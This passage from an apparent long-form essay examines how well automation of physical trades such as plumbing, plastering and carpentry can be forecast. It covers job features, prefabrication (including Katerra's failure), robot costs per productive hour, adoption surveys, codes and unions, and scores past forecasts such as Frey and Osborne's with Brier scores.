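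According to Overcoming Bias' *Automation*, the strongest predictor of automation was whether equipment speed sets the pace of work. This fits the idea that regular, repeated work is automated first. But the machine-set pace could just as well be a result of automation, since a factory that installs a machine usually makes people keep up with it. Scholl and Hanson also found that jobs had changed over the period in ways that made them more suitable for automation, so a forecaster should not treat a trade's features as fixed.

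A better design is to measure the features first and automation later. Sampson, in *Predicting Job Automation*, did this with Frey and Osborne's scores, which rest on O*NET data from 2010. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) lists the nine features used to produce those scores. Four are social, two are creative, and the other three are finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in awkward positions. Those last three are the closest to a plumber's work under a floor.

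Sampson measured automation by workers' own ratings of how automated their jobs were, on a scale from 1 to 5, for 397 jobs in the 2011 and 2023 releases of O*NET. The Frey–Osborne score explained 10.5 percent of the variation in the 2023 ratings and none of the change from 2011 to 2023. Assuming that already automated jobs would stay automated worked much better, since the 2011 ratings explained 46 percent of the variation in 2023.

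Sampson was surprised to find that jobs that were less automated in 2011 were more likely to have become more automated since. Some of this is probably a statistical artefact. Each rating is an average of about 30 workers' answers, so a job that scored unusually low by chance will tend to score higher the next time.

The score's failure to predict change is weak evidence that these features do not delay automation. The average rating fell by 0.12 points over a period when the use of machines and software was not declining, perhaps because workers stop noticing familiar technology. A measure that moves in the wrong direction is unlikely to detect any feature's effect. The score also combines nine features, so the test does not show whether dexterity or awkward positions would have predicted change on their own.

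Employment is no easier to predict. *Within Occupation Changes Dominate Changes in What Workers Do* (2020) found that an occupation's initial levels of automation and repetitiveness were only weakly related to its employment growth from 2005 to 2015. But Anthropic's fifty-year comparison found larger declines in jobs exposed to robots, so a decade may be too short for the pattern to appear.

### Which lag each feature affects

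Irregularity is the best-supported cause of adoption lag, if it means that the object being worked on differs from job to job. Mud and weather alone did not prevent the use of machines on pipelines. The effect of irregularity on capability lag is less certain. Machines for painting buildings came 15 to 20 years after the first painting robot, but fewer engineers may have been trying to build them.

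Limp material has lengthened capability lag in sewing, and regular surroundings and enormous volume did little to shorten it. This is a single case, and the effect of limp material may already be shrinking, since robots can now fold laundry and unfold T-shirts. A forecaster who adds thirty years for cloth because sewing took that long would be extrapolating from machines that could barely see what they held.

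Embodied judgment alone has not reliably lengthened either lag. Engineers recorded it in painting, avoided much of it in bottle making, and left it to people on the tomato harvester. But all three solutions depended on repetition, so a forecaster can learn little from them about judgment in work that differs each time, such as freeing a seized fitting.

The cases hardly test whether improvisation delays automation, because the only clear example, the tie-in, also takes place in irregular surroundings. Costly errors did not keep machines off the main line of a pipeline, where inspectors can check every weld before oil or gas flows through it. To test improvisation properly, a researcher would need cases in which workers improvise in orderly surroundings, as they might in aircraft engine overhaul. A proper test of costly errors would need cases in which a mistake is expensive and nobody can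 find it in time, and electrical wiring behind finished walls might be one.

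## Allowing for redesigned work, cost and rules

Some machines replaced skilled workers without reproducing their skill. Owens's bottle machine made bottles without a glassblower's feel for glass, and the tomato harvester worked because a breeder had produced a tougher tomato. Such changes extend Autor's idea of controlling the environment to the materials themselves, and they may not involve a robot. Forecasters will miss them if they ask only whether a machine could learn a trade's skills. They can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that a machine with the necessary skill will find buyers.

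### Plasterboard and push-fit pipe

Well into the twentieth century, plasterers finished the inside walls of most American houses by hand. They spread two or three coats of wet plaster over thin wooden strips nailed across the frame. Plasterers needed years to learn to keep a coat flat across a whole wall before it set, and each coat had to harden before they could apply the next.

Plasterboard moved most of that work into factories, where machines sandwich gypsum, the mineral in ordinary plaster, between sheets of paper. The boards arrive flat, and workers fix them to the frame, tape the joints and cover the tape with filler. Augustine Sackett patented an early version in 1894, but American builders did not switch to board for most new houses until after the Second World War. A forecaster in 1900 could have correctly judged that no machine could handle a trowel and still wrongly concluded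 that plasterers' jobs were safe. Some of the skill survived, since hiding a joint still takes practice.

Plumbing has changed in a similar way. To solder a copper joint, a plumber cleans both surfaces, brushes on flux, heats the fitting evenly and applies the solder when the metal is hot enough to draw it into the gap. With a push-fit joint, the plumber cuts the pipe square, smooths the end and pushes it into the fitting. Steel teeth grip the pipe and a rubber ring seals it. Flexible plastic pipe also bends around corners, so it needs fewer joints.

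Pushing a pipe into one of these fittings takes much less judgment than soldering, which shortens the capability lag for robots. But a less experienced worker can do it too, so a robot would have to compete with cheaper labour.

### Factory-built housing and Katerra

Prefabrication applies the same idea to whole walls, rooms or houses. The best-funded attempt was Katerra, a Californian company founded in 2015 and led by Michael Marks, who had run the electronics manufacturer Flextronics. Katerra's Phoenix factory made complete walls with windows, insulation, wiring and plumbing already in place, according to the trade publication Construction Dive.

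Katerra's construction chief told gra.world (2018) that the company would frame one Californian project with 25 workers, where another company had bid 150. At a site where Katerra was already putting up walls, the reduction was much smaller, from 80 workers to about 70.

Katerra filed for bankruptcy in June 2021. According to ENR, another trade publication, an executive told the court that the company had gone through $3 billion in financing without ever making a profit. He mainly blamed cost overruns and losses on projects, along with discounts to older clients.

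Architect Magazine's *Katerra's $2 Billion Legacy* reports that Katerra began by selling building materials, but architects preferred products they knew. Katerra then designed its own buildings so it could choose its own products. Buildings vary more than electronic devices, so its orders were too irregular for economies of scale. It also bought traditional architecture and construction firms that had no experience with its standard designs. Developers tended to stay with their usual subcontractors. The architect Ken Lowney told Construction Dive that nobody ever sticks to a factory's standard apartment layouts.

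None of these explanations involves a craft skill that the factories failed to reproduce. Most come from observers and former employees looking back, so they cannot show how much each problem contributed. Katerra also made software and air-conditioning systems and took on projects in India and Saudi Arabia, and a more focused company might have survived. Its failure is better evidence that prefabrication needs steady, repeated orders than that factories cannot build houses. In Sweden, factories build nearly all single-family houses, although these cost more than conventionally built American ones, according to The CMI Group's account of a book by Brian Potter, a former structural engineer at Katerra.

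*Potential Pathways to Scale Innovative Construction Methods in California* (Hawke, Aguilar and Pullen, 2026) cites estimates that factory-built housing makes up less than 5 percent of new homes in the state. The paper also reports savings of up to 20 percent on some three- and four-storey wooden apartment buildings. But McKinsey, a consultancy that gave a similar figure in 2019, found no record of consistent large savings, according to RENX Homes.

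Part of the saving from modular construction comes from lower wages. Wolf Street's *Modular Construction* (2021) compares carpenters at $18 an hour in Boise, Idaho, with carpenters at $50 in the San Francisco Bay Area. A developer who orders from Boise cuts the cost of an hour's carpentry by 64 percent, so carpentry jobs in the Bay Area could disappear without any automation.

### Braverman on deskilling

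Harry Braverman, an American metalworker who became a publisher, thought savings of this kind explained much of the history of work. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), he argued that employers separate the planning of work from its execution. Managers and engineers take over the planning and break the craft into simple steps, which employers can assign to lower-paid workers. Employers also stop depending on craftsmen who understand the job better than their managers do.

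Suppose a job takes eight hours, of which only two need a carpenter who earns $50 an hour. The wages come to $400 if the carpenter does everything, but $208 if a worker paid $18 an hour does the other six hours. This saving requires no machine, and the simpler steps may later be easier to mechanise.

The main reply to Braverman is that deskilling is not a general tendency. New methods create some skills while eliminating others, and employers often profit from their workers' judgment. Berger, Sanneman and colleagues (2020), in *Manufacturing in America*, found evidence for both positions when they visited American factories. At one metalworking firm, very experienced machinists needed about 20 hours to set up milling machines from the 1940s for each job. Lower-paid workers with an eight-week certificate could set up the firm's new computer-controlled machines, often in a few hours. But the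 owner was still buying old machines second-hand because they were more precise and produced more. The firm's workforce had also grown from 15 to 55.

Some managers at large firms wanted a factory without workers, but an equal number rejected the idea because shop-floor workers often suggested improvements.

This reply is less reassuring for a forecast about one trade. A company that replaces three machinists with three engineers may raise the average skill of its workforce without helping the machinists. Braverman could therefore be wrong about work in general but right about a particular trade, such as plastering.

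### Why repair changes more slowly

Most redesign starts with new products, and buildings last a long time. ACEEE, an American energy-efficiency organisation, counts about one million single-family houses completed in the United States in 2025, plus 103,000 manufactured homes. The country has more than 140 million homes in total, so a year's construction, including apartments, adds only about 1 percent. If every builder adopted a new kind of pipe tomorrow, in ten years roughly nine in ten homes would still have been built with older kinds.

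A repair plumber has to connect to whatever previous plumbers left. The same street may contain steel, copper and several kinds of plastic. Nobody can redesign these systems all at once, because millions of owners control them and few will replace a working pipe to make a future repair easier.

Plumbers can still use new materials in old houses. After cutting out the seized elbow, the plumber can rebuild the run with push-fit joints and avoid using a flame near dry timber. The new parts make this last stage easier but don't help the plumber decide whether or where to cut.

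A company can also redesign the repair. Berger and colleagues visited a family firm that had spent years developing a kind of guillotine to slice through a leaking pipe and seal it. The firm sends technicians out with the device because the operation is delicate and risky. In this case, the redesign produced a better tool but still needed skilled workers to use it.

### What an hour of machine work costs

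By Anthropic's estimate, robots compete with people on cost for only 0.3 percent of job tasks, so a forecaster also has to consider price. A simple formula is:

*hourly cost = (purchase + installation + upkeep + supervision over the machine's life) ÷ productive hours*

Productive hours are the hours the machine spends on paid work. It earns nothing while it is idle between orders, in transit or being set up.

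The same formula applies to a computer-controlled cutting machine at Gent Machine Co, a 55-person company in Cleveland. Cyprus Mail's *The robot apocalypse is hard to find in America's small and mid-sized factories* (2021) reports that Gent paid $1.6 million for the machine, which cut the time to make one part from 38 seconds to 7. The other inputs are assumptions: the machine lasts ten years, installation and upkeep average $80,000 a year, a machinist tends it whenever it runs and costs $50 an hour, the same as the Bay Area carpenter, and the old machine is already paid for.

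| Machine | Machine cost per productive hour | Cost with the machinist | Cost per part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old machine | $0 | $50 | 53 cents |
| New machine, 2,000 hours a year for ten years | $120 | $170 | 33 cents |
| New machine, 1,000 hours a year for ten years | $240 | $290 | 56 cents |
| New machine, 2,000 hours a year, but orders end after four years | $240 | $290 | 56 cents |

The new machine costs more than three times as much per hour as the old one, but it makes parts more cheaply if Gent runs it for more than about 1,080 hours a year. If the machinist costs $30 an hour, the saving at full use falls from about 20 cents a part to less than 3 cents.

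Even at full use, the savings would take more than four years to repay the purchase price. Nick Pinkston, who runs an automation software company, told Cyprus Mail that small manufacturers look for payback within as little as three or six months.

Gent's owners twice considered automating the assembly of fasteners for Tesla, their largest customer, but Tesla never promised to keep ordering for long enough. Tesla stopped ordering in 2021, and Gent found another part to make on the cutting machine. It might have been harder to find other work for robots set up for one assembly job.

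Berger and colleagues heard in interviews that a robot accounts for only about a quarter of its installed cost, with programming, conveyors, cameras and safety fences making up the rest. In MIT Sloan, the MIT roboticist Julie Shah puts these extra costs at four to five times the price of the robot, which would make the robot's share a fifth or a sixth.

### Short jobs and long drives

Suppose a building robot costs $100,000 to buy and, by the one-quarter rule, $400,000 installed. If it lasts eight years and needs $20,000 of upkeep a year, it costs $70,000 a year before supervision. On a large site where it works 1,750 hours a year, that is $40 an hour. If one tradesperson paid $50 an hour supervises four robots, supervision adds $12.50 an hour per robot. The total is $52.50 an hour, about the same as employing a person.

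Now suppose the robot does repairs instead and works for only 20 minutes of each hour, with the rest spent driving, unloading and setting up. Its own cost rises to $120 per productive hour. If a person must stay with it the whole time, that adds $150, for a total of $270.

A plumber without a robot also has to drive between jobs and, at the same wage, costs the same $150 per productive hour. A robot that has to travel with a plumber therefore adds to the cost unless it works faster. Even a free robot would save nothing if it worked at the plumber's speed. To be worth buying, it has to finish jobs much faster, travel alone, work with a lower-paid assistant or let the plumber do other work in the meantime.

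### The missing robots

Berger and colleagues interviewed owners and senior managers at 44 manufacturers in Ohio, Massachusetts and Arizona between 2018 and early 2020 to learn why robots were so rare in small factories. Thirty-four of the companies had fewer than 500 employees. The researchers asked what technology each company had bought in the past five years and what had happened to the workers.

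One Ohio car-parts supplier, which Japanese suppliers had bought, had 105 robots, and its Ohio workforce had grown from 120 to 260. The other small and mid-sized Ohio companies that Berger and colleagues studied had bought one robot between them in five years, compared with three for those in Arizona and one for those in Massachusetts. These counts exclude computer-controlled cutting machines, and most of the companies had bought other new equipment.

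Suzanne Berger and Ben Armstrong later wrote about the same problem in *The Puzzle of the Missing Robots* (MIT Industrial Performance Center, 2022). The 2020 interviews suggest that low production volumes explain much of it. Small manufacturers make many different parts in small batches, and the few that had robots used each one for a single operation. One Arizona company took almost seven years to work out which operation its robot could do effectively.

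The 44 companies were not a random sample, since more than half came from an earlier MIT study, but robots are also rare in larger counts of factories. The Body Problem's *The Robots Nobody Bought* cites Census figures showing that only 6.4 percent of American factories have a robot, although those factories employ a quarter of all manufacturing workers. Forecasters will therefore get a much lower estimate of robot adoption if they count factories instead of workers.

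These interviews predate recent robots that learn from demonstrations or follow a language model's instructions. Cheaper programming could reduce the largest part of the cost. If a $400,000 installation includes a $100,000 robot, halving the other costs would bring the total down to $250,000. Owners would still need enough orders to justify buying it.

### Robots on building sites in 2026

BuiltWorlds, a construction-technology research company, surveys contractors every year. BuiltWorlds (2026) used an online questionnaire that took about 15 minutes and also covered vehicles, fuel and equipment purchases. The general and specialty contractors who answered were not a random sample of the industry.

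BuiltWorlds (2026) reports that 79 percent of contractors had used robots on their sites to some degree in 2026, up from 29 percent in 2025. The share that had piloted one on at least one site rose from 12 to 32 percent.

The size of the increase is doubtful. BuiltWorlds' *Sentiment Around Construction Robotics Innovation Rises While Implementation Wavers* (2025) put use at 46 percent in 2025, down from 65 percent in 2024. It counted "automated machinery", which may explain why its 2025 figure is higher than 29 percent. But swings this large suggest that different kinds of firms may have answered in different years. The sample may also be small. Every percentage in BuiltWorlds' *2026 Equipment & Robotics* (2026), a separate report on site robots, is consistent with 31 respondents, though a larger sample could produce the same percentages.

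In that report, 45 percent of respondents used robots for layout, marking on the floor where walls and pipes will go, and 35 percent used them to scan or document finished work. No other use exceeded 6 percent. Sixteen percent used robots regularly across projects and 19 percent selectively, and none called them a standard part of operations.

Most of these machines therefore measure, mark or photograph. Some do physical trade work, such as Canvas's drywall-finishing robot, which Building Design+Construction's *Contractors increasingly view construction robotics favorably* (2025) lists among the tools large contractors were using more. But a contractor who scans one site with a walking robot counts as a user, just like one whose robots finish every wall. The survey is useful evidence of paid use, but it cannot show how close robots are to doing half of any trade's work.

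### Codes and certification

Building codes slow factory-built housing, at least in California. Hawke and colleagues interviewed more than 65 people, including developers, manufacturers, union members and officials. State inspectors check a house in the factory, then local inspectors check the foundations and connections. Interviewees reported that local inspectors sometimes repeated the factory checks or made builders reopen finished work. California also has 540 local jurisdictions that enforce building codes, and a manufacturer that has to alter its design for each town loses much of the advantage of making identical parts. The interviews are good evidence that these problems occur, but many interviewees would benefit from looser rules, and the study did not measure the delay.

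Codes can also make redesign easier. JPMorganChase cites Colorado's statewide code for factory-built housing as a promising example.

Certification may also delay the use of robots. The US Navy urged one Ohio firm to use robotic welding, then took four more years to certify that the welds were reliable, although the firm was already certified for automated welding. Such delays add to the time between a working demonstration and regular paid use, but one case isn't enough to estimate a typical delay.

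### Licensing and liability

Many American states require a licensed person to do or supervise plumbing and electrical work. These rules don't necessarily ban robots, but they may require a plumber to stay with one, which raises the supervision cost in the formula. Licensing may also raise wages by limiting the number of plumbers, which would make robots more attractive. So few robots can do licensed work that there is little direct evidence for either effect on their use.

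Uncertain liability probably delays new methods. The investors and insurers whom Hawke and colleagues interviewed worried about who would pay if a factory-built project failed. Katerra's bankruptcy gave them a reason, because the company's listed debts included $677 million in obligations to sureties, which guarantee to pay if a builder does not finish. If a robot left a slow leak, its owner, its manufacturer and the plumber who supervised it could similarly dispute who should pay.

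Liability can favour machines when they make fewer mistakes. A manager at an American aerospace company told Berger and colleagues that the company automated to improve quality rather than to save on labour, because errors were dangerous and expensive. In the main 2026 BuiltWorlds survey, 75 percent of respondents named accuracy as a benefit of robots, more than named safety or reduced effort.

### Unions and labour shortages

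Evidence from factories gives little reason to expect unions to delay robots much. The MIT Task Force on the Work of the Future (2020) found that worker resistance had done little to slow new technology in European industry. This was partly because the law limited layoffs and leading companies involved workers in planning, so employers elsewhere may meet more resistance. In the United States, regions with many factory robots also have higher union membership, according to Stanford's SIEPR. Both are common where companies make cars, so the link doesn't show that unions encourage robots.

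Construction unions can also influence building codes. California approved PEX, a plastic pipe, statewide only around 2010, after a coalition that included pipe-trade unions fought it in court. A union may therefore be able to delay a new material more effectively than a robot.

Labour shortages raise wages and leave work undone, which gives employers reason to automate. Hawke and colleagues report that California's construction workforce is ageing and that federal immigration policies are worsening an acute shortage of workers. The history of the tomato harvester suggests that employers adopt machines faster when they lose workers. In the BuiltWorlds report on site robots, however, 32 percent of respondents named less manual effort as a top reason for using them and only 16 percent named lower project costs, so contractors may not yet see robots as a cheap replacement for scarce workers.

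A labor shortage can also slow the adoption of robots. Ryan Kelly, of the Association for Manufacturing Technology, told Cyprus Mail that there were not nearly enough people to program and repurpose them. At the Ohio firm with the Navy contract, only five employees, all engineers with university degrees, could use the welding robot.

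## Checking how earlier forecasts turned out

People have been forecasting the automation of physical work for more than sixty years, so some of their forecasts are old enough to score. Forecasters can put the trades in the wrong order or give the wrong dates. These errors need separate scores, because a forecaster who is thirty years too early may still have the order right, which is useful to somebody choosing between two apprenticeships.

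### Simon's twenty years

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work a man can do". By 1985 robots were welding and painting cars, but none could replace a kitchen tap. Simon was forecasting what machines would be able to do, so high prices and cautious employers don't explain why he was wrong.

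Simon's ranking was much better. In a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage companies, he wrote that people kept their greatest advantage in flexible thinking, the flexible use of the senses and hands, and the use of legs on rough ground. This describes repair plumbing fairly well, and machines are still worse at it than at most factory work.

### Japan's construction robots

Japan's large contractors took a narrower approach in the 1980s. Expecting a shortage of young people willing to do dirty and dangerous building work, they set out to build a separate robot for each task. In 1983 Shimizu introduced a robot that sprayed fireproofing onto steel beams. Other machines smoothed concrete floors, fitted ceiling panels, painted outside walls or checked tiles. Thomas Bock and Thomas Linner later catalogued about 200 single-task construction robots, many of them Japanese.

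Many of these robots did their task on a real site, but few stayed in use. A crew had to move the robot from floor to floor, set it up and finish the edges by hand, so a robot that sprayed faster than a worker did not necessarily finish the job sooner. In the early 1990s Obayashi, Shimizu and other contractors tried to solve this by putting a covered factory on top of the unfinished building. Automated cranes placed the beams, robots welded the columns, and the factory climbed to the next storey when one was complete. The contractors put up at most a few dozen buildings this way. Japan's property bubble had burst by then, and the shortage of workers eased as orders fell.

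The contractors' forecast of what the robots could do was roughly right, but they were badly wrong about adoption. They had based their plans on a labour shortage that ended before the robots became cheap.

### A left turn against traffic

Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, who had worked with Autor on the 2003 study of routine tasks, made the opposite mistake. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), they used driving as an example of what computers could not do. They wrote that a driver turning left across oncoming traffic takes in so much at once that "it is hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" behind the driver's behaviour.

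Engineers automated driving without having to discover those rules. Learned vision systems took over much of the perception, and the rest of the solution was quite unlike human driving. By 2013 Google's experimental cars carried detailed three-dimensional maps of the roads, which made navigation much easier, and their sensors covered the front and rear at the same time. Waymo, which grew out of that project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, sixteen years after the book. By early 2026 it was selling hundreds of thousands of rides a week across several American cities.

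These services are still a tiny part of all driving. A million six-mile rides a week would come to 312 million miles a year, about a ten-thousandth of the more than three trillion miles that Americans drive. Levy and Murnane were wrong if the test is whether people pay for driverless rides, but nobody has yet shown them wrong if the test is whether machines do half of the driving. Their argument failed in either case because it depended on machines needing explicit rules. Some enthusiasts expected driverless cars too soon. In 2019 Elon Musk expected more than a million Teslas to be able to work as driverless taxis within about a year.

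### How Frey and Osborne got their probabilities

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, produced the best-known forecast that covers individual trades. They gave 702 American occupations a probability of "computerisation", by which they meant automation by computer-controlled equipment, including robots. They worked in three steps:

1. They held a workshop at Oxford and, with a group of machine-learning researchers, labelled 70 occupations by hand. An occupation got a 1 if they judged that state-of-the-art equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 otherwise. They chose the occupations they were most confident about.
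2. They described every occupation by nine O*NET ratings that stood for bottlenecks to automation. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces represented perception and manipulation. Originality and fine arts represented creativity. Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others represented social intelligence.
3. They trained a classifier on the 70 labelled occupations and used it to assign probabilities to all 702.

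The classifier gives each occupation a score, *f*, which depends on how similar its nine ratings are to those of the labelled occupations. It then turns the score into a probability:

*probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−f))*

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of −1.73 gives 0.15, and a score of 2.20 gives 0.90. The classifier allows for mistakes in the labels, so an occupation labelled 0 can still get a high probability. Waiters, for example, had a label of 0 and got a probability of 0.94.

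Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on half of the labelled occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half. They repeated this a hundred times with different halves. Given a random pair of occupations, one labelled 1 and the other 0, the classifier gave the first a higher score about 89 percent of the time. This is a good result, but it shows only that the classifier could reproduce the experts' opinions. If the experts were wrong about robots, an accurate classifier would repeat their error across all 702 occupations.

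Of the 70 labelled occupations, only plumbers (labelled 0) and sheet metal workers (labelled 1) were construction trades. The figures for electricians, carpenters and roofers are therefore extrapolations, mostly from the labels for occupations such as surgeon, cashier and dishwasher.

### Why dexterity did not lower the risk

Frey and Osborne chose dexterity as a bottleneck to automation, so occupations that need more of it should have a lower probability of being automated. But manual dexterity averages 36 on their scale in the high-risk occupations and 22 in the low-risk ones. Watch repairers and people who sew by hand both got a probability of 0.99.

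Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, looked for the cause. Among the 70 labelled occupations, none of the three ratings for perception and manipulation was clearly related to the label. Among all the occupations, each rose with the predicted probability. The puzzle remained when they used a simpler statistical model, so they attributed it to the labels rather than the classifier. The creative and social ratings followed the pattern Frey and Osborne intended.

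The probabilities for the trades therefore probably depend more on how little negotiation or originality O*NET records for a job than on how hard the job is for a robot. This would explain why electricians got 0.15 and their helpers got 0.74, although both work in the same buildings and the same awkward positions.

O*NET's dexterity scale may also be a poor guide to which tasks are difficult for robots. It gives screwing in a light bulb as an example of low manual dexterity and packing oranges into crates quickly as an example of medium dexterity, but Google DeepMind's humanoid usually failed to screw in a light bulb.

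Coelli and Borland had other criticisms of the labels. The experts judged that machines could do all of an accountant's work, though that work includes interviewing staff and interpreting a company's results. The labelling question also told the experts to assume that enough data existed, but collecting information is a large part of many jobs. A plumber, for example, may open up a wall to find out what pipes are there.

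### Five trades since 2013

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) gives employment in May 2025. The 2013 figures in the table are rounded, so the changes are approximate. The figures for both years exclude self-employed people, who are common in carpentry and roofing.

| Trade | Expert label | Probability | Employees, 2013 | Employees, 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
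| Electricians | None | 0.15 | 540,000 | 757,220 | Up about 40% |
| Plumbers and pipefitters | 0 | 0.35 | 350,000 | 465,840 | Up about a third |
| Carpenters | None | 0.72 | 580,000 | 670,090 | Up about 15% |
| Roofers | None | 0.90 | 100,000 | 135,490 | Up about a third |
| Sewing machine operators | 1 | 0.89 | 140,000 | 104,880 | Down about a quarter |

Total employment rose 17 percent over the same period, from 132.6 million in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2014) to 155.5 million. Apart from roofers, the trades rank by job growth in the order Frey and Osborne's probabilities would suggest, with electricians growing most and sewing machine operators declining.

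This doesn't show that the forecast worked. American building was still recovering from the housing crash in 2013, which makes job growth since then look stronger in every construction trade. Sewing jobs had been moving to countries with lower wages for decades, and people still guide nearly all the cloth. If imports caused most of the decline, Frey and Osborne were right about sewing jobs for a reason that has little to do with their model.

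### The Brier score under two definitions

For several forecasts, the Brier score is the average of the penalties:

*Brier score = average of (p − o)²*

Here *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is the outcome (1 or 0). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and somebody who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe. For example, a forecaster who believes an event has a 70 percent chance expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying 70 percent and 0.30 for saying 100 percent.

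Frey and Osborne did not specify an event or a date, so scoring them in this way requires choosing both. Suppose the event is that machines do at least half of a trade's work in the United States by 2025. That had not happened in any of the five trades. If the event is instead that a trade has fewer employees in 2025 than in 2013, it happened only for sewing machine operators.

| Trade | Probability | Penalty if the event is half the work | Penalty if the event is fewer employees |
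|---|---|---|---|
| Electricians | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Plumbers and pipefitters | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Carpenters | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Roofers | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Sewing machine operators | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| **Average** | | **0.45** | **0.30** |

On both definitions, Frey and Osborne's forecasts score worse than a forecast of 50 percent for every trade. But a small change to the second definition would reverse that result. If the event is a fall in the trade's share of all jobs, carpenters are a borderline case, because their numbers grew at almost the same pace as total employment. Counting their share as having fallen improves the score to 0.21, which is better than always forecasting 50 percent.

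Frey and Osborne ranked the trades better than their Brier score suggests. Under the definition based on employees, only sewing machine operators had the event, so there are four pairs to compare. Frey and Osborne ranked them above electricians, plumbers and carpenters but just below roofers, which makes three of the four pairs correct. Under the definition based on half the work, no trade had the event, so the ranking can't be tested. Five trades are also far too few to judge the 702 probabilities as a whole.

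### Tests on more occupations

Coelli and Borland tested the automation probabilities against employment growth in 701 occupations from 2013 to 2018. Occupations with a probability near 1 grew about 6.6 percentage points less than those with a probability near 0. When they accounted for the older division into routine and nonroutine work, the gap shrank to 2.7 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance. The probabilities on their own explained only 2.4 percent of the variation in growth. Employment in the "high risk" occupations still rose by about 7 percent, and the number of personal care aides, one of those occupations, nearly doubled.

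*The Future of Employment* estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation, but this figure also depends on the threshold for high risk. Frey and Osborne set it at a probability of 0.7, which carpenters only just exceed. Using similar employment figures, Coelli and Borland found that 64 percent of jobs were above a threshold of 0.5 and 31 percent were above 0.9.

In 2022, Michael Handel, a sociologist at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, collected the occupations that widely cited writings on automation gave as examples of vulnerable jobs. There were 11, according to the news summary *AI Hasn't Been So Bad for Jobs*. He compared their growth from 2008 to 2018 with their growth from 1999 to 2009, and with the Bureau's projections for 2019 to 2029. If robots and AI had begun to replace people unusually fast, the later decline should have been steeper than the earlier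 one. Handel found little sign that job losses were accelerating overall.

Handel's test is good evidence against the sudden break that many of those writings predicted. It would not detect machines taking over work at the same slow pace as before. He also warns that an occupational title can cover very different jobs. Some estimates of how many drivers self-driving trucks could replace used a category of three million, although only 1.7 million of them drove heavy trucks, and some of those drove cement mixers around towns.

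All of these tests rely on employment, which also depends on demand. Sampson compared workers' own ratings instead, and also found that the probabilities did not predict change.

### Frey and Osborne's defence

Frey and Osborne's 2013 paper already contains a reply to these tests. They wrote that they were estimating which jobs machines could do "over some unspecified number of years", and that they were not trying to estimate how many jobs would actually be automated. Wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public resistance would all affect the pace. Coelli and Borland accept this, so they asked only whether the probabilities helped explain employment.

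Frey and Osborne note that nobody can tell whether a job is truly computerisable until it has been computerised, at some indeterminate point in the future. This defence is fair, but it means that their probability of 0.90 for roofers could turn out right and could never be shown wrong, because the forecast has no deadline.

"The Future of Employment" (2013) suggested that high-risk jobs could be automated in "perhaps a decade or two" and that readers could treat its probabilities as a rough timeline, which would put the deadline between 2023 and 2033. It also expected the main problems of robot perception and manipulation to remain largely unsolved over that period, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.90 probability of automation it gave roofers. It justified that figure by pointing to prefabrication, which still accounts for only a small share of American building. For 2023, 0.90 was clearly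 much too high. It still looks too high for 2033, though recent jumps in robotics benchmarks make that less certain.

### A ranking that turned upside down

Newer rankings differ from Frey and Osborne's on which work is most exposed. Gao and Huang (2026), in *The atomic structure of work*, used language models to split 1,961 work activities into 15,817 small steps, such as locating a leak or cutting out the damaged pipe. They grouped the steps by their descriptions alone, then compared the groups on several indices. Physical work with tools was the most exposed group by Frey and Osborne's probabilities, and planning and design was the least. Planning and design was the most exposed by recent measures of exposure to AI, and physical work with tools was the least.

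Gao and Huang conclude that an exposure ranking reflects the technology of its time rather than the work itself. They acknowledge that part of the reversal occurs because the newer indices measure something different, mostly what software can do. The reversal does not show that robots threaten roofers less than they did in 2013. But it is a good reason not to keep using an old ranking when the leading technology changes, and a ranking based on language models could be just as short-lived if robots improve quickly.

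### What AI researchers expected

Surveys of AI researchers have the advantage of covering specific physical tasks. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked when a machine would fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee. The median researcher gave a 50% chance of this by about 2022. Late in 2022 a record-setting robot system, SpeedFolding, folded 30 to 40 garments an hour, far slower than a practised person. Robots have since become good at folding, but the question also required matching a shop worker's speed, and most still seem slower. By that standard, the researchers' forecast was at least four years too early, a modest error compared with Simon's.

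The same survey's forecast was a 50% chance that machines would be able to do a truck driver's job by about 2027. Driverless trucks were already carrying freight on a few American highways in 2025, but a truck driver also backs into loading bays, secures loads and deals with breakdowns. Whether the forecast comes true will depend on how much of this other work is counted as part of the job.

Answers in these surveys depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the 2023 round, 2,778 researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, they said 2116. These dates are 69 years apart, although they should be close because occupations consist of tasks. The researchers also expected it to be more than ten years before machines could install the electrical wiring in a new house. A forecaster should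 give more weight to an answer like this, about a specific task, than to either of the general dates.

### Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks, whose doubts about robots' touch data also shape his forecasts, has publicly scored his predictions every January since 2018 and plans to continue until 2050. He usually predicts that something will not happen before a certain date, and sometimes adds a date by which it will. In 2018 he predicted that dexterous robot hands would not be generally available before 2030, and hoped they would be by 2040. He also expected no laboratory demonstration before 2026, and no affordable product before 2035, of a robot that can get around almost any American home, including steps and clutter.

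These predictions have held up well so far. The one about a demonstration probably came closest to failing. In April 2025 Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had never been in, but the robots moved on wheels and could not have climbed stairs. In his January 2026 update, Brooks predicted that deployed robots would remain far less dexterous than human hands beyond 2036.

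Brooks's record is impressive partly because of the form of his predictions. A prediction of "not before 2030" is wrong only if the event happens before then, so it still counts as correct if the event happens in 2060. Predictions that also give a latest date are a better test, but few of those about robots have come due. Brooks also judges for himself whether an event matches his prediction, although he publishes his reasons and readers can dispute them.

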